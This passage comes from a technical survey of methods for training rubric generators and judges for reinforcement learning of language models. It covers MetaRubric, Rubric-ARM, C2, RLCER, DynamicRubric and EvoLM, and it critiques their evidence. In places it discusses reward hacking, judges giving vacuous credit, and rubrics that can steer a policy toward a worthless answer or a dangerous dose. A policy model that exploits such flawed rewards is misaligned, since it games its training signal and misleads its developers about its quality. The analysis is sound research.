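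If an inner run has 500 updates, each on 64 prompts with 8 answers per prompt, the policy generates 256,000 answers. If each update of the generator requires comparing eight generators, or eight sets of rubrics from one generator, it takes about two million answers. A judge that checks ten criteria one at a time then has to give about 20 million verdicts. A hundred generator updates would need about 200 million answers.

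The signal is also weak. One inner run could use up to 32,000 rubrics, all of which would receive the same U. If U is an average over 1,000 held-out prompts, and scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3, U has a standard error of about 0.01, before counting random variation between training runs. That noise could easily hide a small improvement in the generator.

The covariance formula offers a cheaper route. Suppose the policy trains on the average score over all the rubrics that the generator might write for a prompt. The hypergradient then becomes

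(1/β) × average of Cov(true value, rubric's score) × ∇ log(probability of the rubric)

This is the score-function estimator again, with a covariance in place of U. Each rubric now gets its own reward without an inner run, and that reward depends on how the rubric's scores vary with true value across the policy's answers to that prompt. In the first toy case at w = 0.5, a rubric with only criterion 1 would get a reward of 0.106, and one with only criterion 2 would get −0.106. With 64 prompts and 8 answers each, a generator update would need 512 answers of known quality instead of two million answers and eight training runs.

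Using the formula requires knowing how good those 512 answers are. The formula also ignores how training on one prompt changes the policy's answers to others and, like any gradient, does not account for answers such as S until the policy starts giving them. Even so, it gives a reason to train generators on answers of known quality, and it suggests that those answers should come from the current policy.

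A brief literature search found no system that clearly rewards a generator with the measured gain of a policy trained on its rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) is among those that come close. It has several generators each write rubrics for 2,000 user queries, then trains three policies on those rubrics by GRPO. Its own rubrics did best in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and metric. This is a fair measurement of something like U, but the paper uses it only to test finished generators, not to train them.

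In *RubricEM* (2026), a model writes reflections on its earlier attempts at a task and consults selected ones in later attempts. The model is rewarded for a reflection based on a judge's estimate of how useful it will be. This takes much less computation than measuring the improvement, but the reward is only as reliable as the estimate. The revision reward in *EvoRubrics* is a one-step proxy for the policy's improvement.

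### Two loops without a trained generator

*MetaRubric*, from October 2026, alternates between training a policy and revising its rubrics. It prompts GPT-5.4-mini to reword existing criteria and adjusts their weights with a fixed rule, rather than training a generator.

The paper focuses mainly on a judging error it calls vacuous credit, in which the judge passes a criterion that nothing in the answer satisfies. In one example, a patient with a stent asks how often to go for check-ups and whether this depends on the region. The rubric requires the policy to ask where the patient lives. The policy says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for asking.

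To see how common this is, *MetaRubric* had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 answers that had earned credit, deleting whatever the criterion required and keeping the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted general remarks instead, the two judges passed 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some of the edits may have left traces of the required content, but the judges were clearly passing many answers that contained very little of it.

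Such errors can reverse what the policy learns. Suppose four answers score 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, but 0.3 of the first answer's score is vacuous credit. The first answer becomes more likely because its score is above the group's mean. Scored correctly at 0.3, it would be the worst of the four. In the covariance formula, a criterion's score hardly varies with quality if the judge passes answers with or without the required content, however well the criterion is worded.

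*MetaRubric* has the judge give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion. Satisfaction measures whether the answer meets the requirement, coverage measures whether the required content is present, and support measures whether the answer and the permitted evidence back it up. The criterion's final score is the lowest of the three. For example, if a criterion requires the correct sample size, an answer that states the wrong one should score high on coverage but low on satisfaction, while an answer that omits it should score low on coverage. However, the same judge gives all three scores, so if it gives a high satisfaction score to an answer with missing content, taking the lowest score helps only if it still gives a low coverage score.

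Each training prompt also has a second version that changes one relevant fact, such as the patient's age. The two versions have separate rubrics, so a stock answer that ignores the fact should lose points on at least one of them. On most tasks, part of the reward also depends on how well a small model can answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer. If the policy leaves out the information a question asks about, the small model should tend to get that question wrong.

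After a stage of GRPO updates, the outer loop changes the weights. It groups criteria by severity and by how they relate to the prompt's twin, then measures how often the policy fails each group. Groups the policy fails more often than average gain weight. If the policy fails one group 80% of the time and the average is 50%, that group's weights rise by about 3% before the final adjustments. No group's adjustment can exceed about 20%, and a more severe criterion always outweighs a milder one of the same kind.

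Giving more weight to criteria that the policy often fails makes intuitive sense, but it can move the weights away from the direction of the hypergradient. A criterion that every answer fails has the highest possible failure rate, so this rule raises its weight. But every answer gets the same score on that criterion, so its covariance with true value is zero and it cancels out when GRPO subtracts each group's mean reward.

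To revise a criterion's wording, GPT-5.4-mini looks at one of the policy's answers and proposes a clearer version that keeps the same requirement. *MetaRubric* accepts the new wording only if it improves agreement with a set of reference judgements by more than 0.02 on 20 held-out cases and a separate review confirms that the meaning is the same. On HealthBench, 45% of the criteria changed at least once during training.

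The held-out cases guard against wording that suits only the answer that prompted the revision. They do not measure whether the policy improves after training on the new wording, so they are not an outer objective in the sense of U. They are also not very independent, because in the published configuration GPT-5.4-mini is the judge, proposes the revisions, reviews their meaning and supplies the reference judgements, in separate calls. If it made the same mistake in all these roles, none of the checks would catch it.

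The headline result is an improvement of 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points over ordinary GRPO on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. Other variants of GRPO, which leave the rubric alone, did almost as well:

| PubMedQA accuracy | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-e2b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.4% | 70.0% | 51.6% |
| Best other baseline | 76.6% | 76.6% | 70.8% |
| *MetaRubric* | 78.4% | 76.8% | 72.0% |

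The test has 500 questions, so *MetaRubric*'s 0.2-point lead with Qwen3-8B is a difference of one question. Each result comes from a single training run, and the leads over the best baseline could all be due to chance. On the harder part of HealthBench, *MetaRubric* scored 13.0% with Qwen3-4B, against 10.6% for GRPO and 13.3% for the best baseline.

The ablations are more informative about the outer loop. With Qwen3-4B on the same part of HealthBench, freezing both the rubric's wording and its weights lowered the score by 3.2 points, slightly below ordinary GRPO. Removing the evidence checks, which cap unsupported credit, lowered it by 1.2 points. Adapting the rubric therefore seems to have mattered more than the evidence checks, though these results come from single runs.

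*MetaRubric* also trains a new policy from scratch on the final rubrics, which are kept fixed. This is close to measuring U for those rubrics. The policy scored 9.0% on HealthBench, compared with 8.8% before any training and 10.6% after GRPO on the original rubrics. On a test with dental X-rays, the corresponding scores were 21.8%, 20.6% and 23.2%. By this measure, the final rubrics were worse than the original ones, although the policy trained while the rubrics were changing did better than the policies trained on either fixed set.

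The paper's explanation is that requirements emphasised late in training suit a policy that already meets the others, and give a different signal to a policy early in training. If that is right, training should optimise a sequence of rubrics matched to the policy's progress. If the inner problem were solved exactly, the order of the rubrics would not matter, because the best policy for a given rubric does not depend on earlier rubrics. Real training stops well short of that solution, so the order can matter, and a hypergradient for a single fixed rubric would not capture its effect.

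## Training the generator on preference labels or known answers

The covariance reward needs answers of known quality, which many datasets contain. A preference dataset gives two answers to each prompt and labels the better one, and a mathematics dataset gives the correct result. Several systems therefore replace the outer objective, U, with a simpler test of whether a rubric agrees with the labels. With preference data, this test requires one verdict from a judge instead of a full training run, but the generator's reward no longer depends on the policy.

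### Rubric-ARM

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use such labels to train both a generator and a judge. In their system, Rubric-ARM, the generator sees only the prompt and writes a rubric. The judge then reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, works through the criteria and picks an answer. The dataset contains no rubrics, so Xu and colleagues treat the rubric as a latent action, an intermediate step that the data does not record and whose value depends on the verdict it leads to. Both models have the same objective:

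maximise: probability that the judge's choice matches the label

The generator gets a reward of 1 if the judge chooses the labelled answer and 0 if not. The judge gets the same reward, plus a format reward for addressing every criterion, justifying its choice and stating a decision.

GRPO compares six rubrics for each prompt. If four of them lead the judge to the right choice, those four get an advantage of 0.71 and the other two get −1.41. If all six do, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no training signal. This will happen whenever the judge can pick the better answer without a rubric, because even a useless rubric then gets full reward. Each rubric also gets a single reward, so an irrelevant criterion gets as much credit as the one that determined the judge's choice.

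The generator and the judge both start from Qwen3-8B and first learn by imitating synthetic rubrics and transcripts of judging. Reinforcement learning then runs for three rounds, each on new preference pairs from *OpenRubrics*, a dataset by Liu, Xu and colleagues. In each round, the judge trains first, with the generator fixed and one stored rubric per example. The generator then trains against the improved judge.

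### The case for alternating

Xu and colleagues justify this schedule by comparing how noisy the two kinds of update are. Let p be the probability that the judge is right given a certain rubric. Let g_J and g_R be the gradients of the log probabilities of the correct verdict and of the rubric. The variances are:

judge update, rubric fixed: p(1 − p) × ‖g_J‖²

generator update: average of [p(1 − p) × ‖g_R‖²] + variance across rubrics of (p × g_R)

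Randomness in the verdict adds noise to both updates. The generator's update is also noisy because each sampled rubric pushes the parameters in a different direction and has a different probability of success.

The generator's variance is therefore larger unless its gradients are much smaller than the judge's. The exact condition is

‖g_R‖ ÷ ‖g_J‖ > √[(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Cp)]

where C is the variance across rubrics divided by the average of p² × ‖g_R‖². If p is 0.7 and C is 0.5, the generator's gradient has to be at least 68% as large as the judge's. Xu and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because both models write texts of similar length in the same vocabulary, but they report no measurements of the gradients.

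Even if the assumption holds, the theorem only compares a judge update with a generator update. Justifying the schedule would require comparing alternating training with training both models at once. Part of the gap also comes from how the comparison is set up. Storing one rubric per example removes the variation between rubrics from the judge's noise, but if the stored rubric is bad, the judge trains on it for the whole phase. The formulas also omit the group mean that GRPO subtracts. If every rubric led to the right verdict, the formula would still give the generator a positive variance, but its actual GRPO update would be zero apart from the KL penalty.

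The experiments also provide no evidence that alternating updates work better than simultaneous ones, which Xu and colleagues did not try. They did try training the generator before the judge in each round, and the average score over ten benchmarks fell from 74.8 to 72.4. About 70% of that drop comes from a single test of precise instruction-following, where the score fell from 41.9 to 24.4. The swapped order scored higher on four of the other nine benchmarks, sometimes only slightly, so the results are modest support for training the judge first.

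### What Rubric-ARM achieved

Prompting Qwen3-8B to write rubrics and judge with them, without further training, gave an average of 58.9 on those ten scores. Supervised training alone, in an earlier system called Rubric-RM, gave 70.1, and Rubric-ARM's reinforcement learning raised this to 74.8. Most of the improvement over prompting therefore came from supervised training. Rubric-ARM slightly outperformed the judges with 14 to 32 billion parameters in the comparison. It also did best on a set of creative-writing preferences that it had not trained on, with 63.2% against 60.3% for Rubric-RM.

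Xu and colleagues then used the finished system, Rubric-ARM, to train a policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the offline version, the policy writes two answers to each prompt, Rubric-ARM picks the better one, and DPO trains on the pair if Rubric-ARM picks the same answer when their order is swapped.

| Training of the policy | IFEval (instructions a program can check) | Average of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval (open-ended answers) |
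|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3 | 41.0 |
| DPO with Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 48.6 |
| DPO with Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 51.7 |
| Repeated DPO with Rubric-RM | 79.4 | 51.3 |
| Repeated DPO with Rubric-ARM | 80.8 | 53.4 |

In the online version, GRPO trains the policy while Rubric-ARM compares each sampled answer with the policy's default answer, presenting the pair in both orders. The sampled answer earns a reward of 1 if it wins in both orders and 0.5 if it wins in only one. The policy's average over three benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4, compared with 52.3 when RM-R1, a reasoning judge, supplied the reward.

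These are gains in policy quality, which U measures, although the generator was never trained to improve it. It's unclear how much the rubrics contributed, because the reinforcement learning also improved the judge and no experiment freezes one of the two models while training the other.

### Judges that can reject a rubric

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, separate the two contributions. They also deal with the problem of the judge that needs no help, by comparing its verdict with and without the rubric. Their generator sees both answers as well as the prompt, and their measure is the judge's margin:

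margin = log(probability of the better answer) − log(probability of the worse answer)

For each labelled pair, an untrained model writes 16 rubrics. A rubric counts as helpful if it raises the margin and leaves the judge favouring the better answer, and as misleading if it lowers the margin and leaves the judge favouring the worse one. For example, if the judge gives the better answer a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, a rubric that raises this to 0.8 is helpful and one that lowers it to 0.3 is misleading. One that lowers it to 0.55 is neither, because the judge still favours the better answer. The method keeps the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair and uses DPO to train the generator to prefer the helpful one.

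The judge trains with GRPO on the same rubrics. It labels each rubric as helpful or misleading before choosing an answer, and receives reward for a correct label as well as a correct choice. At inference, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards the rubric and the judge chooses an answer without one.

A preliminary experiment shows why training the generator might be worthwhile. On 300 difficult pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time without rubrics and 62.4% with random rubrics from the untrained model. Its accuracy was 74.7% with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly and 49.3% with poorly rated ones. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse, so some of this difference is due to how the rubrics were rated, but the poor rubrics clearly made the judge less accurate than it was with none.

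Across four benchmarks, the full system averaged 78.5% with Qwen3-8B, compared with 74.7% for a judge trained on the same labels without rubrics. The plain judge matched the full system when given rubrics from a model four times as large. With an older base model, Tulu3-8B, the full system's gain was similar (from 55.0% to 58.3%), but rubrics from the larger model raised the score to 70.4%.

The ablations with Qwen3-8B on three of the benchmarks answer the question that Rubric-ARM leaves open. Replacing the trained generator with the untrained one lowered the average from 83.5% to 82.0%, and replacing the judge with one that could not reject rubrics lowered it to 81.2%. Training the generator therefore helped, but letting the judge reject rubrics helped more. When Kawabata and Sugawara replaced most of the good rubrics with bad ones, accuracy fell from 73% to 52% with the judge that could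 not reject rubrics, but only from 76% to 70% with the judge that could.

They also used the judges to choose training pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval, the policy based on Qwen3-8B had a length-controlled win rate of 40.9% after training with C2, 38.2% after training with the plain judge and 37.4% before training. For Tulu3-8B, the rates were 25.0%, 19.0% and 12.8%.

### Known answers as labels

A mathematics problem with a known answer can provide a label for any attempt by the policy, including its latest. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, use such labels to reward the reasoning that comes before the answer. In their system, RLCER, one model both solves the problems and writes the criteria for the reasoning, such as avoiding tangents once a result is established. A separate, frozen model judges whether each attempt meets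 them.

A criterion counts as valid for a problem if it passes two tests across the sampled attempts:

1. The correlation between meeting the criterion and reaching the correct answer is above 0.2.
2. Some attempts meet the criterion and others do not.

The generator's reward is the fraction of its criteria that are valid, plus a format reward. The policy's reward is 1 or −1 for the final answer, plus a score between 0 and 1 on the valid criteria.

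Suppose four of eight attempts are correct. If three correct attempts and one incorrect attempt meet a criterion, its correlation with correctness is 0.5 and it counts. A criterion that all eight attempts meet does not count. This is close to the covariance reward in the previous section, but it depends only on whether the correlation passes a threshold.

With only eight attempts, a meaningless criterion that four of them meet at random would pass 24% of the time. The published test also ignores the sign of a criterion's weight. A sensible criterion with a negative weight will tend to fail, because incorrect attempts will usually commit the fault more often than correct ones. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, there is no correlation to calculate, so the method gives no way to tell which criteria to trust. Rubrics would be most useful for such problems, since the final-answer reward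 is the same for every attempt.

RLCER raised the average score on seven mathematics and science tests by 1.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.9 points for a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with training on final answers alone. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the larger model's accuracy rose from 34.8% to 37.5%. Each model did worse on one of the seven tests. These gains are small, given that each AIME set has only 30 problems.

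The training curves give better evidence that the generator learned something. With the validity reward, the average correlation between the criteria and correct answers rose during training, and the criteria became harder for the policy to satisfy. Without that reward, the correlation stayed flat and the policy's rubric score climbed. Accuracy was higher with the reward, though both versions outperformed training on final answers alone.

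Sheng and colleagues also trained a policy on rubric scores with no direct reward for correct answers, and it still improved. Training on random scores led to no improvement and a sudden drop in accuracy. Known answers still determined which criteria counted, so the result doesn't show that the method would work without an answer key. Sheng and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Why accuracy is not enough

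A rubric that agrees with labels can still be a poor reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for reward models in general. Besides accuracy, reward variance matters, meaning how much the scores differ across the answers the current policy is likely to give.

Their main theorem is that low variance makes training slow, however accurate the reward model is. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

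(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. For a simplified policy that stores a separate number for each answer, they also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a reward model that ranks answers perfectly, yet fast with one that ranks them almost entirely wrongly. Training is fast in the second case if the reward model gives a much higher score to one good answer that the policy already has some chance of producing.

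To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on varying mixtures of the policy's answers and answers from a standard dataset. They made another reward model with perfect rankings by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores without changing their order.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
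|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect rankings, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on one of the imperfect models. Across these runs, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. The negative correlation is largely due to the deliberately squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

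Rubric-ARM and C2 can suffer from the mismatch in the third row because they train on labelled answers from a dataset. A generator could do well on those answers while its rubrics rank the policy's own answers little better than chance. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this mismatch trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. RLCER avoids the mismatch by labelling the policy's own attempts.

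Scores squeezed into a narrow range matter less for rubrics than the theorem might suggest, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which undoes uniform squeezing. Razin and colleagues mainly used a method without that step. Ties are a greater danger, and Jiang, Dong and colleagues, in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, identify them as a common result of adding up yes-or-no verdicts. A generator trained only to separate a labelled pair is not rewarded for separating the much more similar answers that one policy gives to one prompt.

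Developers can check for ties before training by measuring how much an added reward varies across a handful of the untrained policy's attempts, as *RLVP* (2026) proposes. In one of its tests, all 156 attempts by a 30-billion-parameter model scored zero, so the model could not have learned anything from that reward.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), from the same group as Razin and colleagues, examine which mistakes matter in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. In the simplest case they analyse, training promotes an answer at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so a common, mediocre answer can crowd out a rare, excellent one. Suppose a policy gives a mediocre answer worth 0.6 with probability 30%, an excellent one worth 1 with probability 1%, and worthless ones otherwise. The average is 0.19, so training initially promotes the mediocre answer at a rate of 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.123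 and the excellent one at 0.01 × 0.81 = 0.008. If a rubric wrongly gives the mediocre answer zero, which an accuracy test would count as an error, training moves away from that answer and towards the excellent one.

Shang and colleagues also prove that wrong scores for very rare answers do little harm over a limited training time, though the rarity required grows exponentially with that time. This is consistent with the toy case, where the rare, worthless answer S took over the policy only after full training. They used their analysis to design accuracy measures that give harmful errors more weight. These measures usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

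### What labels still provide

Labels are still needed. In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, which used four public reward models, the model with the highest reward variance for every policy also produced the largest rise in its own score. The true reward did not rise as much because the model was inaccurate. The researchers also found that after longer training with an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may fall.

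A generator trained only to spread out the policy's scores could learn to reward length, confidence or a particular layout, since answers differ in all of these. Preference labels penalise such criteria whenever the better answer is shorter or plainer. The labels also stay fixed as the policy changes, which prevents the generator and the policy from drifting together towards a standard that the labels don't support. For this to work, the labelled pairs have to include cases where such criteria would favour the worse answer. If the better answers in the dataset are usually longer, the labels can reward the generator for favouring length.

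Fresh labels on the current policy's answers would address both the mismatch and the drift. But for open-ended tasks, people would have to judge new answers throughout training, so the older, ranked answers in *DynamicRubric* are a compromise.

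## Training the generator to separate the policy's own responses

Labels for the policy's latest answers are hard to get, but a judge can easily score those answers against a rubric. If all the answers get the same score, the policy can learn nothing from the rubric, and a developer can detect this without labels. Three systems from 2026 therefore reward the generator for rubrics that spread the scores out. Each also needs a way to ensure that better answers get higher scores.

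### What a score gap is worth

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric*, from July 2026, justifies this kind of reward with a short calculation. Take the answers that the policy has sampled for one prompt, and scale their probabilities to add up to 1. The average score is the sum of each probability times its answer's score. Moving a small amount of probability, ε, from answer j to answer i therefore changes the average by

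ε × (score of i − score of j)

In the bicarbonate example, answer C scored 1.00 and answer A scored 0.29, so moving one percentage point of probability from A to C raises the average score by 0.007. Moving it from A to D, which also scored 0.29, leaves the average unchanged. Every small update to the policy's probabilities is a combination of such moves, so the gaps between scores determine how much training can gain from these answers.

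This gain is in rubric score, which may or may not reflect quality. The paper therefore sets its target as the average gap between the better and the worse answer in a pair, where "better" comes from a measure that does not depend on the rubric. A gap in the wrong direction counts as negative. This target is closely related to the covariance reward:

Cov(true value, score) = ½ × average of (difference in true value × difference in score)

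The average here is over pairs of answers drawn independently from the policy. The covariance depends on how much better one answer is, while the paper's target depends only on which one is better. Both require the developer to know which of the policy's answers are better.

### A reward that ignores direction

DynamicRubric, the system in that paper, trains its generator partly without this knowledge, using the judge's verdicts alone. Its generator reads the prompt and eight of the policy's answers, then writes yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 5. A frozen judge checks every answer against every criterion. If p is the fraction of answers that meet a criterion, the generator's reward is

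Σ [weight × p × (1 − p)] ÷ Σ weights

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the verdicts on a criterion. It is 0.25 if half the answers pass, 0.11 if one in eight passes, and zero if all or none do.

The four bicarbonate answers show what this encourages. DynamicRubric has no negative weights, so the fault appears here as something to avoid.

| Criterion | Weight | Answers that meet it | p(1 − p) |
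|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 | A, B, C, D | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | B, C | 0.25 |
| Explains the partial correction | 4 | C | 0.19 |
| Avoids giving the full amount without a warning | 1 | B, C | 0.25 |

The reward for this rubric is 2.25 ÷ 15 = 0.15. Dropping the first criterion raises it to 2.25 ÷ 10 = 0.225. This doesn't immediately change the policy's training, because that criterion cancelled out of the GRPO update. If the policy later stopped applying the formula in some of its answers, the criterion would separate them again, and restoring it could raise the generator's reward.

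If the criterion is changed from "recommends about 150 mEq" to "recommends the full 780 mEq", answers A and D pass, B and C fail, and every verdict flips. The pass rate is still one half and the reward is the same, but the policy now learns to recommend the dangerous dose. A criterion unrelated to quality, such as using bullet points, earns the same reward if half the answers meet it.

The first toy case shows that variance is a poor guide to the policy that training will produce. Two thirds of the starting policy's answers meet criterion 1 and two thirds meet criterion 2, so both criteria have a variance of 2/9. The generator therefore gets a reward of 2/9 however it divides the weight between them. But training on criterion 1 alone raises U from 0.50 to 0.70, while training on criterion 2 alone lowers it to 0.30. Their covariances with true value, 1/6 and −1/6, differ only in sign, and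 the variance reward does not depend on that sign.

### Ranked answers as anchors

To supply the direction, DynamicRubric uses Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each prompt. The generator writes its criteria after reading only the policy's answers, and the judge then applies the same criteria to the ranked ones. If Sᵢ is the score of the answer ranked i, the anchor reward is the sum, over every pair with i ranked above j, of

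log σ(Sᵢ − Sⱼ) ÷ [(j − i) × 2^(i−1)]

The logistic function, σ, turns a score gap into a number between 0 and 1. For the top two answers, this term is −0.31 if the better one leads by one point, −0.69 if they tie and −1.31 if the better one trails by one point. The divisor gives that pair a weight of 1, the pair ranked second and third a weight of 1/2, and the bottom pair a weight of 1/32, so the reward depends mostly on putting the best answers in order.

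The generator never reads the ranked answers, so it can't write criteria that fit only them. However, some criteria suited to the policy's answers won't separate the ranked ones. For example, if a criterion concerns a mistake that only the current policy makes, all seven ranked answers will get the same verdict. The criterion will still receive its variance reward, even though the ranked answers can't show whether it favors better answers.

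*DynamicRubric* proves that raising the two rewards together raises a lower bound on the average gap in the right direction. But the proof assumes that agreement with the ranked answers limits how badly the rubric can misorder the policy's own answers. This is the point in doubt, so the theorem only weakly supports the anchors.

The generator's prompt also gives some direction by requiring criteria for which "yes" means a good answer and ruling out criteria about formatting unless the user requested a particular format. The variance reward does not enforce these instructions, but a generator that starts out following them may continue to do so.

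An ablation suggests that this starting point matters a lot. It compares generators by how often their rubrics pick the labelled best answer, averaged over six benchmarks:

| Training of the generator | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-8B) | 37.8% |
| Anchor reward only | 52.7% |
| Variance reward only | 56.9% |
| Both | 58.1% |

The reward that ignores direction worked better alone than the anchors alone, and adding the anchors to it gained only 1.2 points. One likely reason is that these benchmarks count a tie as an error. In a published example, two answers estimate the angular momentum of a hurricane. The untrained generator wrote criteria such as including step-by-step reasoning, which both answers met, and both scored 15 points. The trained generator's criteria, such as calculating the angular velocity from the wind speed and radius, gave the better answer 53 points and the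 other 24.

If most of a generator's criteria already favour good answers, breaking ties will raise its accuracy without adding any information about which answers are better. Results on the two benchmarks with longer lists of answers fit this explanation. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 51.2% on one and from 12.0% to 28.0% on the other, but nDCG, a measure that gives partial credit for a roughly correct ranking, rose only from 0.894 to 0.898 and from 0.762 to 0.779.

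The ablation measures only the generator, so the anchors could help the policy more than the 1.2 points suggest. A criterion that favours worse responses causes a few errors on a benchmark, but during training it moves the policy towards those responses.

### Results with DynamicRubric

The policy and the generator are separate copies of Qwen3-8B. The comparison below includes an untrained model four times the size and policies trained with two reward models. A 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model writes the fixed rubrics from the prompt alone. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judges the finished policies.

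| Policy and reward | AlpacaEval2 | Arena-Hard v2.0 | WildBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 38.5 | 9.0 | 16.4 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 50.2 | 20.8 | 29.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, 70B reward model | 35.2 | 10.3 | 17.5 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, 27B reward model | 50.6 | 15.3 | 22.3 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed rubrics | 58.5 | 15.7 | 25.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynamicRubric | 67.1 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 64.3 |

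With GPT-4.1 as judge, DynamicRubric beat fixed rubrics by a wider margin on AlpacaEval2, 67.1 to 54.1, and still came first on the other three benchmarks. The policy also improved on mathematics, science and coding tests. Repeating the process with Llama-3.1-8B raised its AlpacaEval2 score from 15.3 to 28.7.

The 70-billion-parameter reward model is another example of how accuracy on labelled answers can be a poor guide to usefulness in training. It was right on 85.2% of the pairs in RM-Bench, a test for reward models, compared with 69.8% for the trained generator's rubrics. Yet the policy trained on the reward model's scores did slightly worse on AlpacaEval2 than the untrained one.

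DynamicRubric's lead over fixed rubrics could come from training the generator or from letting it read the answers before writing its criteria. The table can't separate the two because it has no policy trained with an untrained generator that reads the answers. Access to the answers does not help every evaluator. Letting the 27-billion-parameter reward model read the whole set while scoring lowered its policy's AlpacaEval2 result from 50.6 to 48.2, although the same change helped the 70-billion-parameter model.

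The paper also tests whether the generator needs to be updated as the policy changes. In the first round, a generator (G1) was trained on the untrained policy's answers, and a policy (P1) was trained on G1's rubrics. G1 was then trained further on either P1's answers or the old ones. Training on P1's answers improved it more, and further training on the old answers sometimes made it worse. P1 was also trained further, using rubrics from either G1 or the updated generator, and it improved more with the updated generator on all four benchmarks.

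The generator comparison is good evidence for using fresh answers. The policy comparison is harder to interpret, because the updated generator had also trained for longer than G1. Training P1 with the generator that continued on the old answers would separate the effect of fresh answers from the effect of longer training.

Training the policy this way took 3.0 times as many GPU hours as training it with a simple rule-based reward. Training it with fixed rubrics took 2.5 times as many as the rule-based reward, not counting what the larger model used to write the 36,000 rubrics.

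In the live test at WeChat Search, the new model and the one it replaced shared an 80-billion-parameter base. The new model did better on searches, time spent and positive actions, all by statistically significant margins, and it now handles all of the service's AI answers, tens of millions of requests a day. *DynamicRubric* omits the figures because they are confidential. With so many requests, even a tiny improvement could be statistically significant, so the test shows that the method works at this scale but not how much it helps.

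### Treating later answers as better

*EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) ranks pairs of answers without having a person or model compare them. It stores the policy's answers during training and pairs a current answer with one from 20 to 100 updates earlier. It labels the current answer as better, on the grounds that the policy has been improving.

The same Qwen3-8B model serves as both policy and generator, with different prompts, and the two roles take turns training for 50 updates each. The judge is a frozen model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The generator reads the question alone, and its reward is

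0.7 × (score of the later answer − score of the earlier answer) + 0.3 × (1 if the rubric has a valid format, otherwise 0)

Li and colleagues derive a similar objective by treating the rubric as a hidden variable that explains why one answer is preferable. Their derivation gives the logarithm of σ(gap), as in DynamicRubric's anchor reward, but in practice they use the gap itself.

The generator writes the rubric without reading either answer, so the average gap for any given rubric is simple to work out:

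average gap = current policy's average score − earlier policy's average score

The generator therefore gets the highest reward for criteria on which the policy has already improved. If the policy has not begun to meet a criterion, the gap is zero. If the policy now meets a criterion less often than before, the reward is negative, even if the criterion describes something valuable.

In the first toy case, suppose the policy has trained on criterion 1. The share of its answers that meet criterion 1 has risen from 0.67 to 0.94, and the share that meet criterion 2 has fallen from 0.67 to 0.53. The gap is 0.27 if the generator keeps criterion 1 and −0.13 if it switches to criterion 2, so it keeps criterion 1, which is the right one. But if the policy had trained on criterion 2, the numbers would be reversed, and the generator would receive 0.27 for keeping criterion 2, even though training on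 it had made the policy worse.

Unlike variance, this reward favours a particular direction, the one in which the policy has recently been moving. The method therefore depends on the generator's early rubrics being mostly right. This is plausible for a model that already knows a good deal about what makes an answer good, but the method cannot detect whether those rubrics were wrong.

Li and colleagues describe two other ways to build pairs. In one, the model guesses the question behind an answer and then answers the guessed question, which gives a worse answer to the original question. In the other, the policy answers once with the rubric in its prompt and once without, and they treat the answer written with the rubric as better. They present all three methods as the default, but their main result uses only the pairs of later and earlier answers. Those pairs gave a better policy (an average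 of 69.3) than either alternative (68.6 each) or all three methods together (67.8).

An external check on HealthBench questions suggests that the generator did learn to recognise better answers. GPT-4.1 ranked pairs of answers using the physicians' rubrics. When the small judge used the trained generator's rubrics, it agreed with these rankings 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the untrained generator's rubrics and 52.5% for rubrics from GPT-4.1. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

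### Where EvoLM's gains come from

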